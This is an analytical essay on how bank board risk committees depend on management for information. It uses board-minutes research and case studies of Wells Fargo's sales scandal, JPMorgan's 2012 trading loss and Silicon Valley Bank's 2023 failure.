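Minutes don't depend on directors' memories because someone writes them at the time. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied the minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Their 2011 working paper of the same title describes the data in more detail. Each company provided uncensored minutes for one year between 2007 and 2009. The minutes covered 402 board and committee meetings and 2,459 separate issues, and recorded what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and coded each issue by hand.

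| What happened | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Board disagreed, fully or partly, with the chief executive | 2.5% of decisions |
| Directors did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions |
| Board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| Board asked for more information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of issues |

The boards almost always approved what the chief executive proposed, and the risk committee chairs likewise reported little disagreement with management. But in 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to follow the chief executive on at least one issue. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call such boards "active monitors," and Stulz and his co-authors reached much the same conclusion from the interviews.

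Votes are a poor measure of how much influence a board has. At two of the companies, the directors thought the chief executive's budget was much too large. One board made the chief executive prepare a new one. At the other, the chief executive said interfering with it would be close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget. Both boards had the same objection, but the minutes record disagreement only at the first company.

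Requests for information are more useful for judging information dependence, because they show directors looking beyond what managers gave them. The boards asked for more information on roughly one issue every two meetings, with an average of about six issues per meeting. The share of issues that prompted a request varied from 1% at one company to 21% at another. Two of the boards considered similar early retirement plans. One accepted a single cost figure without hearing the assumptions behind it. The other already had a detailed cost breakdown, but postponed its decision until it also knew who would be eligible and whom the company would hire instead.

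Even so, a request shows only that directors noticed a gap, and the minutes do not always record whether they got an answer. At one company, the chief executive stopped reporting operating results to the board because they had become so bad. The directors had been receiving these figures regularly, so they could see that they were missing. After many months they agreed that he was not right for the job and told him so, and he left for another position.

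These companies are also quite different from American banks. They worked in fields such as infrastructure, military technology and housing. Government ministers appointed their directors, who earned at most $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations, where the risk committee chairs said they did much of their work.

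### Channels that reduce information dependence

A risk committee can learn about the bank in several ways besides reading the CRO's reports. The Federal Reserve's guidance and the FSB's list of good practices both recommend most of the following.

| Channel | What it adds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private sessions with the CRO | The CRO can speak without the chief executive in the room | The committee still relies on the CRO |
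| Contact with staff below the CRO | Directors can compare the staff's answers with the CRO's | Staff may not want to contradict their boss |
| Internal audit | A separate team tests whether the risk controls work | Its reports usually go to the audit committee |
| Meetings with supervisors | Supervisors examine the bank themselves and can compare it with others | Their priorities can take over the agenda |
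| Hired advisers | They bring specialist knowledge and experience of other firms | They mostly examine what the committee asks them to |

Private sessions with the CRO are common but not universal. The language models found them at a majority of the banks in the interviews. They are more useful if the chief executive cannot easily punish the CRO for being frank, so the FSB recommends that the board or risk committee have a say in hiring and dismissing the CRO and that the committee approve the CRO's pay. Some large banks have such protections. According to their charters in early 2020, Bank of America's risk committee approved the CRO's appointment and removal, and Huntington Bancshares' committee also approved the CRO's pay.

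Talking to the CRO's staff is the most direct check on the CRO. One chair in the 2021 draft of the interview study asked people at different levels the same questions to see whether their answers matched. Another was wary of reports that marked every risk green and wanted to know the people who put them together. But the evidence that most committees talk to the CRO's staff is thin, because few of the transcripts covered it clearly.

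Internal audit is better established because banks had it long before they had risk committees. At nearly all the firms in the FSB's review, the chief auditor reported findings directly to the audit committee. But few audit teams gave an overall opinion on whether the firm governed its risks well, and some boards received only a summary of audit reports. The risk committee can miss these findings unless it shares members with the audit committee or meets with it.

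Every bank chair the interviewer asked had some direct contact with supervisors, either alone or with the full board. One met the bank's main regulators privately once or twice a year. The FSB recommends that boards meet supervisors at least quarterly. About half of the firms in the FSB's review had used outside advisers to assess at least part of their risk governance.

More channels help only if they do not all repeat the same mistake. Suppose each of three channels has a 40% chance of revealing a bank's dangerous position. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three rely on the same faulty risk model, the chance is still 40%. The CRO, the CRO's staff and the internal auditors may well use the same data, so if they all reassure the committee, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Supervisors and outside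 advisers can add more if they test the bank's figures against other data or other banks' methods.

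## Wells Fargo's risk committee and the figures management left out

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set up a board risk committee in 2011, soon after the Dodd-Frank Act. Its members were the chairs of the board's other standing committees. It had met 31 times by September 2016, more often than the law requires, and its independent chair was willing to criticize managers. Yet the committee did not know how many employees the bank was dismissing for improper sales, although the chief executive and the chief risk officer (CRO) both knew roughly how many.

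The most detailed account of how this happened is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which Wells Fargo's independent directors published after an investigation with an outside law firm. The lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were judging themselves as well as the managers, so their account needs checking against others, but much of it is based on emails and board papers from the time.

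### Sales goals that branches could not meet

The scandal arose in the Community Bank, Wells Fargo's retail arm. Its leaders set each region sales goals for checking accounts, credit cards and other products, and kept raising the goals until 2013. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Under this pressure, employees sold accounts that customers did not need. Some opened accounts without the customer's consent, or changed customers' phone numbers so the bank's quality surveys could not reach them.

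From May 2011 to July 2015, Wells Fargo employees opened roughly 1.5 million bank accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorized, according to a letter from Senator Warren (2017). In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to settle with two federal agencies and Los Angeles.

The misconduct hardly showed in the bank's financial figures. The bank generally closed empty accounts within 60 to 90 days, and only 1.7% of them incurred fees that it did not reverse. Wells Fargo also reported an average of about six products per retail customer, and removing all the suspect accounts would have lowered that average by at most 0.04. Directors who watched profits and losses would therefore have seen nothing wrong. They had to learn about the problem from complaints, investigations and dismissals, and managers controlled most of that information.

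### The people between the branches and the committee

The committee relied on the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, who could warn the board but could not give orders to the business units. Loughlin relied on the risk officers inside those units. The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported directly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary reporting line to the central risk staff. News about the sales goals therefore passed through a subordinate of the executive responsible for them.

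Tolstedt guarded this information closely. In 2012 a regional manager told Loughlin that the goals were unrealistic, and Tolstedt told the manager to stop talking to him. When the central risk staff wanted a presentation to describe the problem's current state, Russ Anderson preferred to describe it orally, because regulators would see the slides.

The directors concluded that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably kept the number of dismissals from the board so that they could deal with the problem on their own terms, rather than to encourage misconduct. This is close to the motive in Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a manager who values control tells a strict board less. The directors had to infer the motive, because Tolstedt refused an interview on her lawyers' advice.

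Other senior managers also knew. John Stumpf, the chief executive and chairman, learned by late 2013 that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales violations, or around 1% of its staff. He took this as good news because it meant 99% were behaving properly. Loughlin heard the figure for 2013 at a management meeting in April 2014, and it worried him. Neither appears to have passed the figure on to the risk committee.

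| Date | What managers knew | What outside directors heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2013 | Stumpf: about 1,000 dismissals a year | No total |
| April 2014 | Loughlin: about 1,000 dismissals in 2013 | Sales practices are now a "focus" for the risk staff |
| May 2015 | 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013, and 1,293 in 2014 | 230 dismissals |
| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 on a later count, and 960 in 2015 | The same figures, in a report to the audit committee |
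| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals since 2011 | The same figure, from a public settlement |

### The presentation of May 2015

Sales practices first appeared on the risk committee's list of noteworthy risks in February 2014, two months after the *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on branch staff. The list contained 19 risks, and sales practices were rated "high." The committee's chair, Enrique Hernandez, wanted to hear from Tolstedt whether the sales goals caused bad behavior. She was due to appear in April 2014 but had jury duty, and did not present to the committee on the subject until a year later.

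Meanwhile, the news seemed to improve. In December 2014 Loughlin wrote to Hernandez that there was a "good story" on sales practices, but that he did not think the committee wanted to hear good stories. Hernandez replied that it wanted to hear about sales practices anyway. In February 2015 managers lowered the risk to "medium," although the internal count of dismissals turned out slightly higher for 2014 than for 2013. When Tolstedt finally appeared that April, she reported that 93% of branches had acceptable sales-quality scores and blamed the remaining problems on individual employees. The committee found her report superficial, and Hernandez called Loughlin and Stumpf to complain.

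On May 4 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank. Hernandez asked for a May 19 presentation on the lawsuit, the wider pattern of sales practices and what the bank had done about it. Stumpf read a first draft and told the drafters that the committee would probably want more, including the number and percentage of employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations.

A revised draft included the percentage, about 1% of the regional bank's employees in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer asked where the figure came from. The Community Bank and the legal team then discussed and deleted it on a conference call. Every participant interviewed claimed not to remember the discussion or the reason for the deletion. The directors concluded from the emails that Russ Anderson, backed by Tolstedt, had most likely argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended it and supplied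 the counts for each year.

At the meeting, managers told the committee that the bank had dismissed 230 employees after an investigation that began in Southern California and spread to the rest of its branches. They said the cause was deliberate misconduct by employees, not the sales goals, and that the bank's controls had worked. The 230 dismissals came from that one investigation, which identified suspects using a threshold of 50 changed phone numbers in three months. They made up about 9% of the 2,522 people who had left the Community Bank over sales violations in those two years.

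The committee reacted angrily. Hernandez attacked the filter, and one participant wrote in an email that members felt blindsided by even 230 dismissals. Still, they left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed between 200 and 300 people, mostly in Southern California.

The directors write that the committee had expressly asked for the total, but their own chronology supports this less clearly than one would expect. It records Hernandez asking for the broader context and Stumpf guessing that the committee would want the number of dismissals, but it quotes no request for a total from the committee itself. If the members had asked for one, they apparently took 230 to be the answer. At one of the Israeli companies whose minutes Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, directors could tell when the chief executive stopped reporting results because they were used to seeing them. Wells Fargo's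 committee had never seen the total and had received a smaller number instead, so the omission was much harder to notice.

### Why the other channels did not correct the figure

Wells Fargo's directors had nearly every other source of information a risk committee can use, including internal auditors, consultants and supervisors, but none of them gave the committee the total in 2015.

In December 2013, the same month as the newspaper article, the internal auditors rated the Community Bank's process for detecting sales violations "effective" because the bank was catching and dismissing offenders. By that logic, more dismissals were a sign of good control rather than of a bad sales system. In 2012 the auditors had also checked whether the bank's pay plans encouraged misconduct, but they mainly read the plans and did not interview the bankers who worked under them. In February 2015 the auditors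 told the board's audit committee that their reviews of sales practices had found nothing to report.

In August 2004 a manager in internal investigations at Wells Fargo wrote that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they failed, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals. The chief auditor received a copy, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

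The audit committee received scattered references to sales misconduct from at least 2002. Some were in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, alongside embezzlement, loan fraud and other employee offenses. Others were in reports on suspicious activity, where improper sales came under "false statement," one of 21 categories in 2009. Russ Anderson also told the head of corporate security that his wording made the problem sound worse than it was. A determined reader might have spotted a trend, but the documents gave directors no particular reason to look for one.

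Consultants did not help much at first. In 2013 the board approved hiring McKinsey to review the bank's whole risk function. McKinsey's 402-page report mentioned the need to manage risks from sales but did not describe the misconduct.

Supervisors had some of the facts. According to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) discussed about 700 employee complaints with senior managers in 2010 but did not make the bank investigate them. OCC examiners also failed to follow the agency's policy on telling the board what they had ordered the bank to fix. In 2014 and 2015, the Federal Reserve wrote to the bank about its weak risk management but addressed the letters to Stumpf.

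The directors learned more about the problem mainly when someone outside the bank made it public. Sales practices went on the committee's list after the newspaper article and were rated "high" again after the lawsuit, and the board learned the total for all five years from the 2016 settlement. The reporters and the city attorney did not depend on Tolstedt for information, while the bank's auditors and risk staff mostly worked with what her division gave them or left her to fix the problems they found.

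### What the directors did with what they knew

After the May 2015 meeting, the bank hired the consulting firm Accenture to review its sales practices and the accounting firm PwC to analyze the harm to customers. The board devoted most of its October meeting to the subject. In December, Hernandez and the lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, told Stumpf over dinner that Tolstedt could no longer lead the Community Bank effectively.

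She stayed for seven more months. Tim Sloan, who had just become her immediate boss, asked for six months to assess her, and most directors thought this reasonable. In February 2016 Stumpf urged the board's human resources committee to treat her like the other senior executives when setting pay for 2015. Several members objected, but the committee did as he asked.

The directors admit that they should have centralized the risk staff earlier, so that risk officers did not work for the executives they were checking. They also admit that they should have insisted on detailed plans and measurements instead of accepting assurances that the problem was under control, and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

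Only the first of these would have changed who supplied the information. The board supported spending an extra $60 million on risk staff for 2014, and by early 2016 the bank had more than 10,000 people monitoring risk. But thousands of them still reported to the business units, and the bank didn't begin moving them to the central risk organization until that year.

The correct figure might not have changed much. In May 2016 the audit committee received the totals for 2014 and 2015, which added up to 2,287, but the bank didn't announce the end of its sales goals until September, five days after the settlements became public. The May report also showed that dismissals had fallen by almost 30%, though, and Sloan was already discussing Tolstedt's replacement with the board. The missing number probably explains only part of the board's slowness.

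### How far to trust the directors' account

Four directors led the investigation. According to a California State Assembly paper, they included Sanger and Hernandez, whose own committee was under examination. The same four also had to advise the board on shareholders' demands for lawsuits over the scandal. In such derivative suits, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually because they believe its directors or managers have failed in a legal duty such as oversight. The four therefore had strong reasons to emphasize what managers had hidden from them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that their report failed to find the root causes, offer solutions or restore trust.

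The Federal Reserve was also more critical of the board than the directors were. In February 2018 its head of supervision told Sanger that he did not appear to have started any serious inquiry or led the other directors in pressing managers for information (Gibson, 2018, *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company Board*). This is hard to reconcile with the directors' account of a board that asked tough questions. The explanation may partly be that Hernandez asked most of them. But even he went a year without the total after criticizing two presentations within a month.

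Two other letters went out the same day. In *Accountability as Chair of Wells Fargo & Company Board of Directors*, Gibson (2018) faulted Stumpf for not ensuring that the full board got detailed and timely reports. In *Performance of the Wells Fargo & Company Directors*, Gibson (2018) told the whole board to improve the reporting it received. Both letters cite the directors' own report, so they do little to confirm it independently.

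The House Financial Services Committee's Democratic staff had thousands of documents from regulators and the bank, and looked mostly at 2016 to 2019, when the directors knew about the scandal. The board did not act quickly even once it had the facts, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem. In November 2016, two months after the settlements, the director James Quigley complained to federal consumer regulators that the board was spending too much time on sales practices, and he wanted less detail in its papers. A year later the board's vice chair, Elizabeth Duke, asked the same agency why it was writing to her instead of to the department manager. The staff also reported that, until 2017, a bank policy had allowed managers to withhold documents from the board by invoking attorney-client privilege.

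*Uniquely Flawed* (2020), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reached a similar verdict on the board. Karen Peetz, who became chair of the risk committee in 2017, told the staff that the board should have removed some managers sooner, including Sloan, who had succeeded Stumpf as chief executive. She resigned partly because her colleagues were unwilling to hold managers accountable. The two parties disagreed about which regulators to blame and whether the bank was too big to manage, which makes their agreement about the board more persuasive. The board's dependence on management for information is therefore a good explanation for what happened in 2015, but a poor one for the years after 2016.

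### Penalties and the cap on growth

Wells Fargo (2017) put the board's pay penalties at more than $180 million, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt. Eight other senior executives, among them the heads of risk and audit, lost their 2016 bonuses. But in February 2014 and February 2015, Loughlin and the head of human resources had advised directors that sales problems did not justify cutting anyone's pay. The OCC fined Loughlin $1.25 million in 2020.

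The penalty on the bank itself was more unusual. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. The Federal Reserve acted partly because it found that serious problems had not properly reached the board, since the bank lacked an effective firm-wide risk framework.

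The cap lasted more than seven years. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. Growth of even 18.5% would have added about $350 billion to Wells Fargo's $1.9 trillion in assets. If those extra assets had earned 1% a year, the bank would have made about $3.5 billion more in annual profit, or about 19 times the 2016 penalties.

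### Whether the cap did what the board could not

Before 2018, regulators had mostly tried private pressure. The Federal Reserve and the bank signed a confidential agreement on risk management in 2013, and Fed supervisors wrote critical letters for the next four years without getting the changes they wanted. The cap gave shareholders, and the directors they elect, a much stronger reason to care whether the bank made those changes. Unlike a one-time fine, the cap became more expensive each year that the bank failed to satisfy its supervisors.

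At first the bank's leaders seemed to care more about lifting the cap than about fixing the problems behind it. The Federal Reserve rejected their first plan in May 2018 as "materially incomplete." In June, Sloan proposed asking for more time, partly to convince the regulator that lifting the cap was not the bank's only goal, and Duke and Quigley agreed with his reasoning. The Federal Reserve rejected the second plan in March 2019. In April 2019, Amanda Norton, the new CRO, warned colleagues she was hearing that people were cutting corners on work the order required.

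These shortcuts did not get the cap lifted, because the bank could not decide for itself when the work was finished. The order required an outside review, and the Federal Reserve made its own assessment. It removed the cap on June 3, 2025, but kept the rest of the order in force (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the order in March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The cap probably helped to do what the board had failed to do, but one bank's history cannot show how much. A new chief executive, Charles Scharf, took over in October 2019, much of the board had changed, and other regulators also had orders in force. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. On that view, the cap supplemented the board by making neglect expensive enough for directors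 and managers to do their jobs, while the outside reviews gave supervisors evidence that did not come only from managers.

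## JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. As at Wells Fargo, managers had not told the board's risk committee what they knew. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 is harder to attribute mainly to directors' lack of information, because much of the danger was visible in the bank's published accounts.

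### How JPMorgan's position grew

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's excess cash. It also held credit derivatives as part of a hedging strategy. The value of these contracts depends on whether companies pay their debts. In December 2011 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief financial officer told the office to shrink this portfolio before new capital rules arrived, according to Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick's *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (2014). But the traders also had to keep trading costs low and preserve the chance of a profit if companies unexpectedly went bankrupt.

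These aims conflicted, because selling a large position quickly is expensive. Instead of selling, the traders added new positions meant to offset the old ones. In a March 2013 report, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. By then the bank could not easily close out its positions.

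### A new model that halved the measured risk

In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The Senate investigators found no matching reduction in its positions.

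Some of the drop may have come from a spreadsheet error. The specialist who developed the model had never built one like it, and staff copied data into Excel by hand. One step was supposed to divide the change in a price by the average of the old and new prices, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a price that rises from 100 to 110, that would give 4.8% instead of 9.5%. JPMorgan's task force concluded that the error probably halved measured volatility, as Financial Advisor reported. Value-at-risk rises and falls roughly in line with volatility, so the error would have lowered it too.

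Other measures still showed the danger. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels from January through April. In February, one measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to what it did lose. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage." The bank's risk staff had seen the warnings, but a limit does little good if the people who receive the warnings can explain them away.

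### What JPMorgan's risk committee could have asked

A panel of JPMorgan's directors reviewed the loss and concluded that the dangers were not reported by managers to the risk committee "as they should have been," so the committee had no chance to address them. Newspapers were writing about the trades by early April, and Dimon dismissed the reports as a "tempest in a teapot." On May 10 he disclosed a $2 billion loss, which later tripled. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that senior managers had also failed to tell the board's audit committee promptly about the breakdown in controls.

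The panel's recommendations, which JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists, suggest what the committee had been missing. They include more systematic reports on:

- the approval of risk models;
- the setting of significant risk limits;
- the response when the bank exceeded those limits.

The panel also recommended that the risk committee approve any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer (CRO) and that internal audit employ people who understood risk. It noted that the board already followed some of its recommendations.

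The panel agreed with the substance of the report in which the management task force blamed several executives, including Barry Zubrow, who had run risk management. Fortune (2013) reported that Michael Pryce-Jones of Change to Win, a shareholder group that had campaigned for changes to the board, thought the risk committee deserved the same criticism as Zubrow.

JPMorgan's risk committee was short of expertise. Its three members were the president of a natural history museum, the chief executive of an industrial manufacturer, and an investor who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. Among the six largest American lenders, only JPMorgan had no former banker, regulator or finance professor on its risk committee, according to Treasury & Risk (2012). JPMorgan also gave money to the museum, but the museum's president still counted as independent because the donations were less than 2% of the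 museum's revenue.

Richard Clayton, also of Change to Win, argued that nothing in the members' careers suggested they would have known what to ask the CRO. John Biggs, a former JPMorgan director, replied that a risk committee oversees the bank, not individual trades, and he blamed the auditors and regulators. Both have a point. No director could have asked about a position that managers left out of the reports. But an experienced member might have asked at every meeting (the committee held seven in 2011) which limits the bank had exceeded and which models it had changed. The answer to either question would have led the committee to the investment office, and neither question requires knowledge of credit derivatives.

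JPMorgan's 2012 risk committee would probably have failed the experience requirement that Regulation YY later imposed, so the case is modest evidence for that requirement.

### Why JPMorgan survived

JPMorgan could afford the loss, as it earned a record $21.3 billion in 2012 and its depositors did not panic. Dimon told the Senate Banking Committee that the bank's strong capital had limited the damage, according to *The Senate Banking Committee Discusses JPMorgan’s Trading Loss with CEO Jamie Dimon*, a hearing summary by the industry group SIFMA. He had an interest in saying so, but the bank's profits support his claim. A smaller bank with the same gap in its oversight could have failed. JPMorgan's board cut Dimon's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million.

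### SVB's committee and its missing risk officer

SVB mostly served technology and life sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as their deposits grew, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. The bonds lost value when rates rose. On March 8, 2023, the bank disclosed a $1.8 billion loss. Depositors, most of whose money was uninsured, then tried to withdraw more than $42 billion in a day, Banking Dive reported. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

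On paper, SVB had an active risk committee. In 2023 it had seven members, including the chairs of the board and all its committees, according to Fortune (2023). Wells Fargo had designed its committee similarly. SVB's committee could also hire, evaluate and dismiss the CRO, which is more than JPMorgan's panel had asked for. It met 18 times in 2022, more than twice as often as the year before, according to Banking Dive, which cited the bank's proxy statement.

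For much of that year, however, the committee lacked its usual main source of information, a permanent CRO. In early 2022 the bank began talks with its CRO, Laura Izurieta, about her departure, and she stepped down on April 29, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). She stayed as an adviser until October. Her successor, Kim Olson, started in December according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), or in January according to Fortune. SVB therefore had no permanent CRO for about eight months, while interest rates were rising quickly.

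The committee may have held the extra meetings because the directors were worried, because they were trying to do without a CRO, or to deal with the many problems that supervisors had raised. We can't tell from the number of meetings what the committee worked on.

### How SVB made its interest-rate risk look smaller

A bank can estimate how much value it would lose if interest rates rose. Depositors who accept less than the market rate become more valuable to the bank as rates rise, and this gain offsets part of the loss on its bonds. The longer the bank assumes these depositors will stay, the larger the offset, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

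Suppose a bank has bonds worth 100, deposits of 92 and equity of 8. The bonds have a duration of four years, which means that their value falls by about 4% for each percentage point that rates rise. Let *D* be the duration the bank assumes for its deposits. If rates rise by two points, the loss of equity is roughly:

(100 × 4 × 0.02) − (92 × *D* × 0.02)

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Loss of equity |
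| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 8.0 | 3.7 | 4.3, or 54% |
| 3.5 years | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6, or 20% |
| 0 (depositors leave at once) | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0, or 100% |

With a limit of 30%, this bank could get back under it by changing *D* from 2 to 3.5, without selling any bonds. SVB did something similar. The Federal Reserve found in its April 2023 review of the failure that SVB had exceeded its limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped down, the bank changed its model to assume that deposits would last longer, which reduced the measured risk. In the review's *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve criticized SVB for changing its assumptions instead of fully addressing the underlying risks. SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose, because managers were focused on short-run profits and worried more about rates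 falling.

JPMorgan's traders and SVB's managers thus both got relief from a limit by changing how they measured risk. A new model is sometimes better, so a board can't forbid all such changes, but it can insist on seeing the risk figure under both methods for a while.

### What supervisors had told SVB

Supervisors' findings came from outside the bank's management, so they should have made the board less dependent on management for information. The Federal Reserve's review lists what supervisors told the bank.

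| Date | What supervisors told SVB |
| --- | --- |
| May 2021 | Liquidity is "strong," and everything else is "satisfactory" |
| November 2021 | Six problems with liquidity, including stress tests and weak oversight by risk managers and auditors |
| May 2022 | Material weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July and August 2022 | Governance and controls are deficient, but sensitivity to market risk is still "satisfactory" |
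| November 2022 | A problem with how the bank simulates and models interest-rate risk |

In July 2022, supervisors presented the "deficient" rating to the board in person, so the directors knew that they considered the board's oversight inadequate. But supervisors did not change the bank's fairly reassuring grade for market risk, which includes the risk from rising interest rates that later ruined the bank.

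The warnings were also easy to miss among others. When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings from supervisors, not counting a few on consumer compliance. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six liquidity, and only one interest-rate risk. A committee that gave each finding equal time would have spent most of its time on subjects other than liquidity and interest-rate risk.

Supervisors themselves hesitated to act. In late 2021 they considered rating SVB's governance deficient but decided they lacked enough support, because another team had recently found the bank satisfactory. On December 1, 2022, they wrote an internal memo warning that clients had withdrawn $49 billion that year and that selling bonds to pay them would mean large losses. The memo went to senior Federal Reserve officials. Supervisors had also planned an informal enforcement action, called a memorandum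 of understanding, but it was still in draft when the bank failed.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that supervisors should have acted earlier or more forcefully. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) mainly attributes the failure to the bank's concentrated customer base and uninsured deposits, its emphasis on growth and its large holdings of long-term bonds.

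### Information, expertise or will

The Federal Reserve's review concludes that SVB's full board did not get adequate information from management about the bank's risks. That may well be true of the modeling change, which a director could easily have missed. But the bank's annual report for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, compared with about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let the bank leave these losses out of its profits and capital as long as it did not have to sell the bonds. The directors also knew who their depositors were, so they had most of the information they needed to ask what would happen if those depositors left.

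A lack of expertise could explain why nobody asked. To see the danger, someone had to connect the losses on the bonds with the fact that depositors could withdraw their money, and a risk report might cover these in separate sections. An experienced bank risk manager would probably have made the connection, though the supervisors, who had seen many banks, were also slow to make it.

Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that UBS took over in 2023, is a reason not to expect too much from expertise. In 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an American investment firm, could not pay what it owed. The chair of the board's risk committee, Andreas Gottschling, had been the CRO of Erste Group, a large Austrian bank. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the board, mainly blamed managers and risk staff in the investment bank, who had failed to act while Archegos exceeded its limits. Gottschling's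 experience was little help when other people were responsible for dealing with those breaches. Critics also thought the board had too few experienced bankers, which makes the case an imperfect test of whether expertise helps.

At SVB, the directors' willingness to act seems to have mattered at least as much as what they knew. Selling the bonds or buying new hedges in 2022 would have hurt profits immediately, while waiting might have paid off if rates had fallen. Once the unrealized losses had consumed most of the equity, shareholders had little left to lose by waiting, and the theory of risk-shifting predicts excessive risk-taking in that situation. This incentive could have mattered even if the directors didn't consciously reason this way. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, according to the review's *Executive Summary*. If other directors agreed, they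 may have seen the weaknesses as a normal stage in a bank's growth.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also attributes the failure to poor judgment. In January 2025 it sued 17 of SVB's former directors and officers for negligence and breach of duty. It alleges that they held too many long-term bonds, removed hedges as rates were rising and let the bank pay its parent company a large dividend when the bank was already in trouble. These are one side's claims, and the FDIC has money at stake because the failure cost its insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

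### What reports on failures leave out

Case reports are good at showing how a failure happened because investigators can read the emails and establish what managers knew, what directors heard, and when. The statistical studies could not have found the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet or the change in SVB's assumptions. The cases also refute some simple claims, such as the claim that a committee will notice a large risk in time if it meets often.

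They are much worse at showing how often poor oversight leads to failure, because investigators choose banks that have already failed or lost money. Suppose 40 of 100 banks give their boards poor information, and three of these 40 fail, along with two of the other 60. Investigators would find poor information at three of the five failed banks, or 60%, but 37 of the 40 banks with poorly informed boards did not fail. The failure rate would be 7.5% for those 40 banks and 3.3% for the other 60, and nobody could calculate either figure from reports on the five failures alone.

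In the Financial Stability Board's 2013 review, about 42% of the firms fell short on at least one criterion for the information their boards received, and most of those firms did not later fail.

Investigators also know the outcome when they write. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledges that its staff wrote the SVB review quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. The finding on interest-rate modeling now looks like the one that mattered, but in November 2022 it was one item on a long list. JPMorgan's projected loss of $6.3 billion likewise stands out because it came true. To judge fairly the risk manager who dismissed it, we would need to know how many similar projections had been wrong.

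The reviews may also be self-serving, since JPMorgan's managers and directors reviewed their own bank and the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision. Both were fairly critical of themselves, and the Senate investigators and the inspector general provide some check. But a supervisor is likely to emphasize the board's mistakes, much as Wells Fargo's directors had reason to emphasize what managers hid.

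### Looking for a committee that stopped a risk

Well-documented cases of a board risk committee stopping a dangerous position are hard to find. The best-known example of a large bank that retreated in time is Goldman Sachs. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, its chief financial officer met with traders and risk managers in December 2006, after the mortgage desk had lost money for several days in a row, and they decided to reduce the firm's exposure to subprime mortgages. The decision came from managers who saw the trading results every day, and outside directors had no visible part in it.

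Boards may still succeed often. If a committee persuades managers to cut a position, the bank has no loss to investigate and usually no reason to publish the minutes. The risk committee chairs Stulz and his co-authors interviewed said they mostly settled disagreements before meetings, which would leave even less of a record. The Israeli board that made its chief executive rewrite an oversized budget had a small, documented success, but the dispute was about spending. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found it only because they had uncensored minutes from companies that had not failed.

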